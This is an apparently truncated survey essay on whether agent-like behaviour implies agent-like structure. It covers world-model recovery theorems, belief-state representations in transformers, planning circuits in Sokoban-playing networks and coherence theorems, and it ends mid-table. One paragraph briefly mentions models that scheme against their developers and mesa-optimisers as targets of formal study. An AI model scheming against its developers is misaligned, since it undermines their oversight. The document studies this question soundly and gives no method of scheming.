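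Proving that different agents' memories converge requires the strongest assumptions. Nayebi gives every history a profile, which records for each test whether "yes" or "no" is right by a margin of at least γ, or neither is. If two policies have vanishing regret and neither memory makes distinctions beyond these profiles, their memories are the same except for the names of the states. As with the smallest finite-state machine, uniqueness depends on excluding superfluous distinctions, which training doesn't generally do.

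The proof also assumes that whenever two profiles differ, some test requires clearly opposite reports. This assumption fails for the noisy signal with γ = 0.2. The next reading is 1 with probability 0.79 after 1, 1, 1 and 0.68 after 0, 1, 1. The profile is "yes" after the first history and "neither" after the second, but no test requires opposite reports with that margin. The assumption is better suited to environments where histories lead to sharply different predictions than to those where evidence accumulates gradually.

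### Belief states in trained networks

Experiments on neural networks can test whether training produces the kind of memory these theorems describe. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. The belief state is the posterior distribution over the hidden states given the symbols so far. If η is the row vector of current probabilities and T(x) is the matrix of probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another, the belief state after observing x is ηT(x) divided by the sum of its entries.

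Different belief states can lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. Suppose a process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, and an observer doesn't know where in the cycle it started. After the observer sees 0, 1, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the one after it is certainly 0. After 1, 0, the next symbol is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 0 only a quarter of the time. An observer who stored only the prediction for the next symbol couldn't tell these two cases apart.

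In their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and a fractal pattern of possible beliefs. They fitted a linear map from the network's residual stream, the list of numbers that its layers read and add to, onto the correct beliefs. The map reproduced the fractal, and the pattern collapsed to a point when they shuffled the pairing of beliefs with inputs. But in Mess3 the beliefs and the next-symbol predictions are linear functions of each other, so a linear map can't be used to tell which of them the network represents.

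Their other process provides better evidence. It emits two random bits and then a third bit that shows whether they differ, and it has 36 belief states, many with the same next-symbol prediction. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the true beliefs, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. For distances between next-symbol predictions, R² was only 0.31. They had to combine all the layers to recover the beliefs, because the last layer can discard whatever the next prediction doesn't need.

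The theorems don't completely explain this result. Training for prediction rewards accurate probabilities and not just correct bets, so it resembles Nayebi's choices between tests and lotteries. But a transformer has access to every earlier symbol, so it doesn't have to pass everything through a small memory as Wentworth's regulator does. It could in principle recalculate each prediction from the sequence. Recurrent networks, which carry a fixed-size memory from one step to the next, are closer to Wentworth's setting. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that the same geometry occurs in both kinds of network, and interprets a transformer's attention mechanism as building this geometry by moving information between positions.

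Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six existing language models not trained on such data, in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave the language models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols and then levelled off. A linear map fitted to 1,000 later positions recovered the beliefs at 4,000 others, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the process and language model.

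High decodability alone is weak evidence, because a model's activations contain a lot of information about recent symbols. Balcells and colleagues found that activations recorded on one process also predicted the beliefs for other versions of that process, and predicted them better than the correct beliefs for the first process did. Their interventions are more convincing. The model's predictions stayed about as good when they altered the part of the activations the linear map had identified but kept it consistent with the correct belief, and became much worse when they put an unrelated belief there.

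The models' behaviour would not have revealed this. The main model's final predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a rule that uses only the last three to five symbols. On 10 of the 20 versions of two process families, the smallest model did no better than a rule based on the latest symbol. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the language models could predict well, so the study doesn't show how the representation changes as performance declines.

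Ordinary text is a harder case, because nobody knows its true hidden states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) avoids this problem by generating text with a hidden variable that moves around a ring of eight states. A model trained on the text represented the correct beliefs linearly, but its R² was only about 0.08 higher than that of a control model that had seen the eight states equally often. The paper attributes this difference to knowledge of how one state leads to the next, so most of the fit came from recognising the current state. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on ordinary text, and found 13 candidate groups of features. Only a few passed a test of whether the supposed belief predicts more than any single feature does, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

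All these networks predict sequences that their outputs can't influence, so the experiments test memory but not control. A closer test of the Gooder Regulator theorem would train recurrent networks with a small memory to buy tickets on the noisy bit. One group would always face a price of 0.5, and another would face varied prices, shown only after the readings had ended. The theorem predicts that the second group's memories will distinguish posteriors of 0.8 and 0.985, while the first group's don't have to.

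## Partial results on planning and goals

The theorems on world models test policies with predictions and bets, so they can only establish predictive structure. Nayebi accepts this limit and writes that different tests select for different structure. None of those tests requires a policy to compare plans or to contain a goal of its own. An informal argument and a series of experiments on trained networks address planning, and an older family of theorems about choices addresses goals.

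### The compression argument for general search

Training might produce a planner, or it might produce a large collection of stored responses. Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, gives reasons to expect a planner, building on earlier work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. He means the search process of his interface definition, which accepts a broad range of goals. The argument has four steps:

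- Training favours compact policies. If a policy needs fewer parameters, more of them are free to take any value, so the policy fills a larger volume of parameter space and training is more likely to find it.
- If training includes a wide variety of problems, a policy has to be general to do well.
- A compact policy will be general because it has a few widely useful parts, not many specialised ones.
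- A search process is such a part, because one process can serve many goals.

One difficulty with the last step is that search is slow without heuristics, and a general search process would save nothing if every goal needed its own. Wentworth replies that heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, helps a driver plan a route to almost any destination. There are also general ways to produce heuristics. One is to drop some of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem and use its solution as a guide. Ignoring the walls of a maze, for instance, gives the straight-line distance to the exit.

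He adds that search is recursive. A planner looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle may first look for one from Los Angeles to San Francisco. A search process can call itself for this only if it accepts any destination instead of being hard-wired for Seattle.

Each step of the argument needs a proof. For the first, suppose that every parameter a policy needs must lie in one particular half of its range. A policy that needs 100 fewer parameters then fills 2^100 times the volume. But training moves gradually from a starting point and doesn't sample the whole space evenly, so a proof would have to show that training finds policies roughly in proportion to their volume. The evolved circuits are already a counterexample to the third step, because their shortest solution was not modular. The argument also leaves out running time, and a short planner may be far slower than a long list of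 responses.

### A candidate milestone theorem

The step from compactness to search is the easiest to isolate, because one can study it without a theory of training. One example is a policy for a fixed maze of n cells, which is given its current cell and the goal cell and must output the first move of a shortest route. Storing a move for every pair of cells takes 2n(n − 1) bits, with two bits to encode one of four directions. A map takes at most 2n bits, which record whether each cell has a wall on its east side and on its south side. With 100 cells, the stored moves take 19,800 bits and the map takes 200. If a search routine takes 2,000 bits, a program containing the map and the routine is about nine times shorter than the stored moves. With nine cells, the stored moves take only 144 bits and are much shorter than the search program.

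If the 100-cell maze has no loops, a program of less than 5,000 bits can handle all pairs without searching. The cells are numbered in the order in which a wall-following walker first enters them, so the cells in each side branch have consecutive numbers. For each cell, the program stores its number, the last number in the branch beyond it, and the direction back towards the walker's starting point. This takes about 16 bits per cell, or 1,600 in total. At each move, the program enters the branch off its current cell that contains the goal's number, or goes back if none does. It always takes the shortest route, but it never looks more than one cell ahead.

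Somebody had to explore the maze to work out these numbers. A better target would give the program a new maze each time and include the preparation in its time limit:

- **Environments:** random mazes of n cells, with loops. The program receives the whole maze, the start and the goal together.
- **Policies:** programs up to a fixed length, with a limit on the total time before the first move.
- **Competence:** the first move belongs to a shortest route in at least a proportion 1 − δ of cases.
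- **Conclusion:** before it moves, the program computes some intermediate value from which a simple decoder can read at least a proportion 1 − ε of the later moves. Changing this value changes the route the program takes. As δ goes to zero and n grows, ε goes to zero.

The decoder has to be simple because the maze determines the shortest routes, so a powerful decoder could find the later moves from the input alone. A fair test requires the same decoder to fail on the raw maze. It also helps that the conclusion avoids the word "search", because, as *Searching for Search* points out, there is no settled account of what search is or of which algorithms neural networks learn. The conjecture may well be false, since some fast method might find the first move without computing anything that reveals the later ones. Such a counterexample would show that choosing well doesn't require a plan, even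 when the maze is new.

### Plans inside networks that play Sokoban

Researchers have found intermediate values of this kind in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

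In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network for such tasks called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It learns by model-free reinforcement learning, meaning its designers reward it for success but give it no world model or planning routine. Each of its three layers has a memory with the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The layers update these numbers in three rounds, called ticks, before each move. DRC networks solve more levels if they have to wait a few steps before moving, which looks like planning but could have another cause.

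Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the memory of one such network. They define an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They looked for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, one for each of the four directions and one for "never".

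Bush and colleagues read these facts with linear probes, which compute weighted sums of the 32 numbers at a single square and have only 160 weights. The probes did far better than similar probes trained on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped them, though it helped the raw-board probes a good deal, so the network stores most of this information at the square concerned. When they made the network wait for five steps, the probes predicted its later moves increasingly well over the 15 extra ticks, as one would expect if the network was still improving a plan.

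They then tried to change the plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The network normally took the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the first step of the long route to one square. An attempt succeeded only if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated this with directions from random probes.

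| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer walk, trained probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Longer walk, random probes | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Longer push, trained probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Longer push, random probes | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random probes' results had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the comparison is least certain for box pushes in the first layer. The interventions also blocked the short route at every step, but they specified only the start of the long route, and the network had to complete it.

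Bush and colleagues describe their results as the first mechanistic evidence that a model-free agent can learn to plan. They have good evidence for two parts of their definition of planning, that the network forms plans and that these plans influence its moves. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from selected examples in which the decoded plan first follows a blocked route and then changes.

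Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explain how such changes can happen. They studied another DRC network with the same number of layers and ticks, and could read its plan without probes. Of the network's 96 channels (32 in each layer), 59 carry parts of a planned path. A high value in a "right" channel at a square means that the box or agent there will move right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step reduced the proportion of solved levels by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

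The plan grows through the weights that connect these channels. One set of weights copies a high value from a square to the next square in the channel's direction, so it encodes that a move in that direction changes the position by one square. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so an alternative can take over. If two paths compete for a box, the one with the higher value suppresses the other. Using this account, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, and the network solved a 40 × 40 level despite having trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They found the same main mechanisms in four other trained networks.

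They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues goals through internal reasoning, and that this settles whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist. The evidence for an internal planning process is strong. Whether the process is general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense depends on how broad a range of goals such a search must accept. The network can plan for targets anywhere on the board, but these experiments do not show that it could accept a different kind of goal, such as keeping every box away from the walls. The network also lacks separate parts, since the path channels contain both the plan and something like an evaluation of it, and the weights between those channels contain part of the transition model.

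These networks could serve as a shared test case for structural theorems, but only if a theorem makes predictions about them that could be wrong. Predicting that there is a plan somewhere is too vague. A useful theorem would take the network's size, computing time and success rate, and predict how many later moves a probe of a given size can read and how often changing the plan will redirect the network. It should also predict where plans are absent. Bush and colleagues saved a version of their network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The versions whose plans the probes could read better also benefited more from waiting. A theorem in Altair's form, with a lower bound on structure that rises with performance, could be compared with the whole series instead of a single finished network.

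The DRC network's architecture complicates this test because it has a patch of memory for every square and repeats the same calculation at each one, which makes it easy to extend a path one square at a time. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in another type of network and in the game Mini PacMan, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. If a theorem's premise concerns only performance, its prediction must also hold for networks that don't have memory assigned to each square.

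### What coherence theorems establish about goals

A policy may plan well even when its goal is unclear. Coherence theorems approach the question of goals through an agent's choices. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives the general idea that if no consistent ordering of preferences fits an agent's behaviour, the agent must be using a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none. For example, an agent with cyclic preferences pays for a series of trades that leaves it with the item it started with.

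The complete class theorem is the most direct link between dominated strategies and expected utility. Suppose there are two possible worlds. Policy A scores 4 in the first and 0 in the second, policy B scores 0 and 4, and policy C scores 1 in both. Neither A nor B alone dominates C, but tossing a coin to choose between them does, because it gives an average of 2 in each world. C is also not the best choice under any probabilities for the two worlds, because A or B always has an expected score of at least 2. The theorem states that, in general, a policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible worlds.

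A common criticism is that any behaviour maximises some utility function, since one can always assign the highest utility to whatever the system does. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, avoid this by giving utility only to the state of the world at a final time T. Their environment is fully observed and contains no chance, and the policy's choice may depend on the current state and the time. The value of a state at an earlier time is the highest value the policy could still reach from it:

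V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1),

where the maximum is over all states S′ that are reachable in one step. Suppose that two states both lead to A or B, and the policy chooses A from one and B from the other. If the policy is optimal, A must be worth at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, so their values are equal. Working forwards from A and B, the final states that the policy reaches from them must also have equal values. If a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, the policy is optimal only when every outcome is equally good. Conversely, if the chains leave at least two separate groups, one can rank the groups by the policy's choices and obtain values that aren't all equal.

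For example, suppose there are three rooms, each reachable from every room in one step. A policy that always stays where it is can be optimal only if all three rooms have the same value. A policy that always goes to room 2 is optimal if room 2 is worth 1 and the others 0. In this environment, the theorem excludes a policy only if its last step can end in every room. This is true of 6 of the 27 possible last-step rules for three rooms, and of about 1 in 2,756 for ten rooms. Every other rule avoids at least one room, so it is optimal if that room is worth 0 and the others 1. The theorem therefore excludes some behaviour in this environment, but requires very little steering.

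The restriction to final states is essential. If the policy could also earn utility along the way, rewarding each of its moves heavily enough would make any policy optimal. *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, an earlier post, considers only long-term utility for the same reason. Wentworth and Lorell expect the theorem to extend easily to nearly optimal policies, with values that differ by at most a small amount instead of being equal. Hidden states are much harder to handle, because a value that depends only on the current state no longer makes sense when the policy doesn't know that state. Wentworth and Lorell would also like such a theorem to derive the policy's implied probabilities. This would be a good partial target because it would connect a result about goals with the results about memory.

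### Thornley's objection

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley disputes the claim that an agent risks following a dominated strategy unless one can represent it as maximising expected utility. He finds that none of the theorems cited for this claim proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and two similar ones derive a utility function from axioms, but don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that certain degrees of belief expose an agent to a sure loss, but put no constraint on its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that the agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them.

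Completeness is the main point of disagreement. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If it still has no preference, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent its preferences.

The usual argument against gaps is that they allow a sure loss. Suppose the agent can take the egg with the dollar, or move on to a choice between the album and the egg alone. It might move on, since it doesn't prefer the egg with the dollar to the album, and then take the egg alone, since it doesn't prefer the album to that, losing a dollar for nothing. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has refused the egg with the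 dollar takes the album. He shows that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the choices ahead, the rule prevents every such loss and never requires the agent to act against a preference.

One commenter replied that the title relies on too narrow a definition of "coherence theorem", and that completeness seems reasonable for a powerful and useful system. Thornley answered that he was disputing even the weak claim that every agent without a utility function follows a dominated strategy in at least one situation. He is right about what the cited theorems prove, and the reply about definitions doesn't affect this. A review posted under Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* adds that the theorems also assume preferences that never change and don't depend on the path taken, and that neither people nor financial markets fit these assumptions well.

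The toy theorem sets a different standard, and Thornley's agent can fail it. Suppose the agent faces one of three separate choices, and its policy is to take the egg with the dollar over the egg alone, the album over the egg with the dollar, and the egg alone over the album. Its preferences allow all three choices. But each choice is optimal only if the chosen item is worth at least as much as the other, so the policy is optimal only if all three items have the same value. Thornley's rule doesn't prevent these choices, because the agent has turned nothing down before.

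The agent loses here too, though not in any single series of trades. If the three choices are equally likely, it ends up with each item a third of the time. It could instead take the egg with the dollar in the second case and the album in the third. It would then have the egg with the dollar two thirds of the time and the album one third, which is the same lottery with the egg alone replaced by the egg and a dollar. An agent that compared whole policies in advance would prefer this, if it judges lotteries by the usual independence axiom. Whether incomplete preferences lead to a loss therefore depends on whether the agent chooses a policy in advance or makes each choice when it arises.

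### Why a utility function need not be stored

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Rohin Shah that coherence pushes advanced systems towards consistently making certain outcomes more likely. Even if she is right, this is only a reason to expect agent-like behaviour, which is the premise of the agent-structure problem. A reader of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* objects that people move too easily from "we can represent it as a utility maximiser" to "it looks like one internally".

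The proof of the toy theorem shows why the second claim doesn't follow. An observer constructs the values by sorting final states according to the policy's choices. The policy "always go to room 2" needs one stored move, and it is equally optimal for the values 0, 1, 0 and for 3, 7, 5. Nothing inside it corresponds to one set of values more than to the other. A commenter on Thornley's post makes the related point that his agent, which has incomplete preferences and a memory of its refusals, may look after enough choices as if its preferences were complete.

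The Sokoban network is a real example. It was trained with a penalty of 0.1 per step and usually takes the shorter of two paths, so an observer would probably describe it with a utility function that penalises length. But Taufeeque and colleagues found no such penalty in the values along its planned paths. The preference for short paths comes from how fast paths grow. They grow by a few squares per tick, so a short path usually connects a box to its target first and then suppresses the longer one. The researchers used this to make the network choose the longer of two paths.

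A proof that a system contains a goal needs a premise that forces the system to store it. Suppose a policy starts in a hall with four exits, and a sign shows which of four rooms it must reach. The sign disappears before the policy moves, and nothing it observes later reveals the answer. By the argument about merged histories in the previous section, a deterministic policy that always succeeds must be in a different memory state for each of the four possible signs, so it needs at least two bits to record its goal. This proves only that the policy contains a label for the goal. The Sokoban studies don't test this kind of storage, because the targets stay visible throughout. Training the same kind of network on levels where the targets disappear after the first observation would show whether it stores them separately from its plan or whether the plan is its only record of the goal.

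## Judging whether a result counts as progress

In 2022 Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 to anyone who found a precise statement of the agent-structure theorem and proved it before Wentworth did. A disproof could also win if it came with a proof of a well-motivated weaker statement. Partial contributions would earn a proportional share, and the prize would shrink to zero over about twelve months. This seems to be the only offer so far to pay for partial progress towards the theorem.

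Wentworth quotes the offer in his post on the problem, but neither he nor any commenter mentions a payment. A full payment is very unlikely, because Altair wrote in 2024 that there was not yet even a conjecture to prove. Somebody may have received a smaller sum, but the offer as quoted gives no way to calculate a proportional share, so Kwa would have had to decide what each lemma or special case was worth.

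Wentworth was willing in principle to judge entries for such prizes if the announcement linked to his post and stressed that he expected people to misunderstand the problem. If more than about four entries arrived, somebody else also had to remove those that fell into a trap he had already described. He explained that good alignment problems are usually not fully formalised, so a judge ends up telling entrants why they have solved a different problem, which is stressful. In the comments, he added that entrants may introduce extra conditions, such as robustness. He considers it subjective whether a condition is too restrictive, and thinks the judge should decide in hindsight and give reasons. This is a sensible way to run a prize for a vague problem, but it means nobody can tell in advance whether a result will count.

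### The strict position

Wentworth gives no credit to a theorem that shows only that a system behaves as if it had a model or a utility function. He names the standard coherence theorems and the Good Regulator theorem as examples. This rule fits one of his aims for selection theorems, which is to learn what to look for inside a trained network, because a theorem about the network's choices can't provide that.

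The rule is easier to defend for a complete solution than for a partial one, because a behavioural result can refute a structural claim. Suppose that two environments have different transition models, and that one fixed policy does well in both. A mechanism that runs this policy needs no accurate model of either, so the claim that every competent system contains one is false. The theorem on one-step goals in *General agents contain world models* is a result of this kind. It concerns only behaviour, but it rules out any structural theorem that concludes from the same premise that the system contains an accurate model. A positive result about behaviour achieves less, since it shows only that there is no counterexample of this kind. It still deserves some credit, because such a counterexample would make the structural theorem false.

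Wentworth also sets a higher bar for a disproof than for a proof. He takes the claim to be that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure under at least one plausible way of making the terms precise, so a proof needs only one such framework, while a disproof has to cover all of them.

Alex Flint asked whether finding one system that steers distant parts of the world without a world model or planning would be enough to disprove the claim. Wentworth replied that it could be in principle, but that he might look at the counterexample and conclude that the problem description had left something out. He wants a disproof to show that nothing basically like the claim is true. The risk is that people could then amend the claim after every counterexample, so that none ever disproves it. One safeguard, as with the conditions on steering, is to accept an amendment only if it doesn't mention models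 or plans.

The higher bar makes less sense for somebody who wants to apply the theorem. Suppose a safety researcher hopes to infer from a network's performance that it contains a planner. If there is a proof in one framework and a counterexample in another, the researcher can't draw that conclusion until somebody shows which framework describes the network. The proof and the counterexample therefore need the same kind of support before either is useful.

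### The graded position

Altair, who works on simpler versions of the claim with his colleagues at Dovetail, values a disproof as highly as a proof because he expects either to make him less confused about agents. Intermediate results could also help him formalize a common kind of argument about dangerous AI. People often argue informally that training is likely to produce a certain kind of model, such as one that schemes against its developers, because there are many such models, or unlikely to because there are few. Altair hopes to turn these into formal counting arguments, and theorems well short of the full claim could provide the tools.

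Wentworth's wider programme is also more lenient than his criteria for the prize problem. According to LessWrong's page on selection theorems, a selection theorem need not address every question about agents, and it can describe a general property of optimal policies, or of most of them, without mentioning selection at all. Wentworth's 2021 list of questions for such theorems includes whether an agent has a well-defined world model, whether it searches inside that model or directly in the world, and whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. A theorem can answer one of these questions without answering the others, so the Good Regulator theorem can be on his list of selection theorems and still not count as progress on the agent-structure problem. Crediting each result only for the question it answers removes much of the disagreement.

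Some supporters of the programme think "agent" is too narrow a target. Training and other optimisation processes may produce powerful systems that don't fit the usual picture of an agent, so these supporters want the theorems to cover whatever such processes select. A proof that training favours some other organisation, without a separate model and planner, would then count as a success, because it would be a selection theorem in its own right and not merely a refutation. In practice this view differs little from Altair's, since he would welcome the same proof.

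A later review of Wentworth's 2021 post raised a different doubt, suggesting that selection theorems might be too hard for the field at that stage. The reviewer found the post valuable but had seen little research on the subject in the following couple of years. That observation is now out of date, since most of the recovery and memory theorems discussed here appeared between 2024 and 2026. The doubt about difficulty is harder to dismiss, because nearly all of those theorems concern what a policy does or has to remember, and on the strict position such results hardly address the problem.

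### What the papers claim about internals

Richens and colleagues write that an agent that satisfies their premise must have learned a predictive model of its environment, regardless of its training and architecture. They conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and that this removes a key reason for trying to do without models. More exactly, they say that learning such a policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning an accurate world model. They add that the theorem doesn't establish whether the policy uses the model for planning, or what the agent knows about its environment in any deeper sense.

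Nayebi makes a stronger claim about internals, which is that an agent must have "predictive, structured internal state" to achieve low regret on suitable tasks. He contrasts this with classical results in control theory, which show that an optimal controller can use belief states but not that it has to. Harwood and colleagues are the most cautious and claim only to measure how much information about the world a policy contains.

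### A lookup table that passes the recovery test

Richens and colleagues define an agent as any map from histories and goals to actions. A lookup table is such a map, so their theorem applies to a table that performs well enough. An environment the size of the one in their experiment, with 20 states and 5 actions, has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. For each combination, an observer offers the pairs of bets described earlier on fifty trials, for k from 0 to 50.

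A table needs one opening move for each pair of bets, or 102,000 entries. After the opening move, the policy only has to keep returning to the right state and taking the right action there. Another 400 entries are enough for this, one action for each pair of current state and destination. The table doesn't count successes, predict the next state or compare two options. Yet if somebody who knows the environment fills it in correctly, a policy that follows it plays all these bets optimally. The theorem's proof uses only these bets. A table for all the goals in the theorem's premise would be vastly larger, but it still wouldn't do any of these computations.

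The observer can recover the transition model from these entries, because the point where the table switches bets gives an estimate of each probability. The table therefore "contains a world model" in the theorem's sense, meaning that the policy's choices determine the transition probabilities to within the error bound. Whether a system contains a model in this sense depends only on its choices for every goal and history, whatever its internal structure.

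This sense of "contains" is weak but not empty. The observer uses the same algorithm in every environment and gives it only the policy, so the facts about this particular environment must come from the policy. A probe trained on a network's activations doesn't provide the same assurance because, as Richens and colleagues point out, it can be unclear whether the network or the probe holds the model. Barring an extremely lucky guess, whoever or whatever filled in the table also had information about the environment. "Must have learned" is therefore a fair description of the process that produced the policy, even if the policy itself is a table.

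The table cannot, however, use this information for anything new. Richens and colleagues suggest that learning a small set of simple tasks can imply enough knowledge to generalise, in principle, to any task. The table contains that information but has no entries for other tasks, so somebody would have to extract the model and plan with it. The model also cannot be corrected in one place. If the probability of a transition changed from 0.3 to 0.6, a system that stored and consulted the transition probabilities would need new values for only one state and action. In the table, the switching point for bets on this transition would move from 15 to 30, so 15 entries would have to change, as would others elsewhere.

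This difference suggests an experiment in which researchers alter the supposed model in one place and check whether all the choices that depend on it change accordingly. The interventions on the Sokoban network's plans were a test of this kind. Richens and colleagues warn that using such consistency to establish a world model risks circular reasoning, because an agent that adapts properly to interventions must already have a causal model. The warning is right for a theorem that assumes this consistency, but an experiment doesn't have to assume it, because the researchers observe whether the choices change.

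### Whether a summary of the past is internal structure

Nayebi defines memory as any function M of the history h through which the policy's choices pass. In symbols,

π(· | h, g) = π(· | M(h), g)

for every betting goal g. The definition doesn't refer to any part of a machine. The complete history satisfies it, with M(h) = h, and so does any summary that keeps everything the policy responds to. The coarsest such summary merges two histories exactly when the policy responds in the same way to every goal after both. "The memory must distinguish these histories" therefore means that the policy must respond differently after them, which an observer can check without opening the system.

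This becomes a fact about a device's internals if we also assume that the device can access the past only through its present internal state. Such a device can respond differently to the same goal and the same latest observation only by being in a different state. If good performance requires a different pattern of responses after each of 1,000 histories, the device needs at least 1,000 internal states, or about ten bits of memory. The assumption fails for a robot that leaves marks on the floor and reads them later, and for a transformer.

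Even with this assumption, the result concerns the number of states and the distinctions between them, but not how the device is organised. A device that records every reading and looks up its answers in a table can satisfy the theorem as well as one that updates a belief. Nayebi's definition of a predictive world model is equally broad. It includes any internal mechanism sufficient to determine or approximate the tests' probabilities, such as a complete record of the past with a suitable table attached. His memory theorem comes closer to internal structure than the recovery theorems because it limits what a device can forget, but it doesn't show that the device contains anything Wentworth would call a component.

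The premise also falls short of agent-like behaviour, because the policy's reports don't affect the environment. Nayebi argues that using a separate report loses no generality, because any agent can commit internally to one of two plans before it acts. But a policy can answer prediction questions well without steering anything. To apply the theorem to the agent-structure problem, someone would have to show that steering the relevant environment requires answering those questions well.

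### Limits that apply to every implementation

A recovery theorem implies a minimum amount of information that every implementation of a policy must carry, though it doesn't establish how the policy works inside. Suppose the observer's estimates of the transition probabilities are never wrong by more than ε. If one policy were competent in two environments, the observer would get the same estimates in both, so each transition probability could differ between them by at most 2ε.

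For deterministic policies with a goal depth of 101 and a shortfall of at most 0.1, the error bound in *General agents contain world models* never exceeds 0.075. Environments in which a certain transition has probability 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 therefore require five different policies. If there are 100 combinations of state and action, each with one such free probability, there are 5^100 environments (slightly more than 2^232), and no two can share a policy. So in any fixed programming language, fewer than one in a thousand of these policies can have a description shorter than 222 bits, whether they are planners, neural networks or lookup tables.

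Supporters of selection theorems compare them with lower bounds in the study of algorithms. For example, five items can be ordered in 120 ways, but six comparisons between pairs have at most 64 possible outcomes, so any method that sorts five items by comparing pairs sometimes needs at least seven comparisons. This argument applies to all such methods, even ones nobody has invented, and doesn't require describing how any of them works.

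A structural theorem could build on such a limit by adding a cap on length. In the example with 2,000 transitions, the table uses 51 bits per transition for the opening moves, although the switching point fits into six. A program that stored the switching points and compared k with the relevant one would need 12,000 bits plus a short rule, less than an eighth of the table's 102,000 bits. A cap between these two sizes would exclude the table but allow the program, whose stored numbers are the transition probabilities multiplied by fifty and rounded. The cap wouldn't complete the proof, because another short program might mix the same information in a less readable form. Evolved circuits have shown that the shortest solution needn't have separate parts.

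A length limit cannot be used to infer structure from information in the theorem of Harwood and colleagues, because the best policy carries k log₂ m bits of information, which is exactly the length of the list of its actions. A limit that excluded the list would also exclude most of the policies. The inference requires tasks for which a table is much longer than the information it carries.

### Why the Gooder Regulator theorem doesn't solve the problem

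Q Home, commenting on Wentworth's post about the agent-structure problem, asked why the Gooder Regulator theorem doesn't already solve it. No one in the thread answered. It is a good question because the theorem is also Wentworth's, deals with hidden state, and reaches a conclusion about what a memory contains.

The main reason is that the theorem assumes the structure that a solution would have to derive. Its regulator loses access to the data before it learns its task, so all the information has to pass through the stored summary. Solving the agent-structure problem would require proving that a world model with a limited interface exists.

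Q Home also asked whether the separation between world model and search process should be in space rather than in time. The summary in the Gooder Regulator theorem separates what happens before the task arrives from what happens afterwards, but Wentworth's definition of a world model requires a boundary between one part of the system and the parts alongside it. So a regulator could satisfy the theorem even if its summary were spread over all its components, with no such boundary.

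The theorem's scope is also narrower in other ways. It requires exact optimality and minimal memory, and a trained network normally has neither. A table can replace the search process, and the regulator does not need to contain its own goal because its task comes from outside.

The Gooder Regulator theorem could still supply one step of a solution. If somebody proved that efficient systems have to compress their observations before they know their task, the theorem would determine what the compressed version must distinguish. Q Home also asked whether formalising the informal arguments for general-purpose search would at least partly solve the problem. It probably would, because those arguments address the search process, which the theorem leaves out. A proof would still have to connect the two parts.

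### Questions to ask of a claimed result

Five questions bring out most of these differences:

- Is the conclusion about the system's internals, or only about its behaviour?
- Do the premises exclude lookup tables?
- Does the result cover environments with hidden state?
- Does it allow imperfect performance?
- Does it establish anything about planning or goals?

| Result | Conclusion about | Excludes tables | Hidden state | Imperfect performance | Planning or goals |
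|---|---|---|---|---|---|
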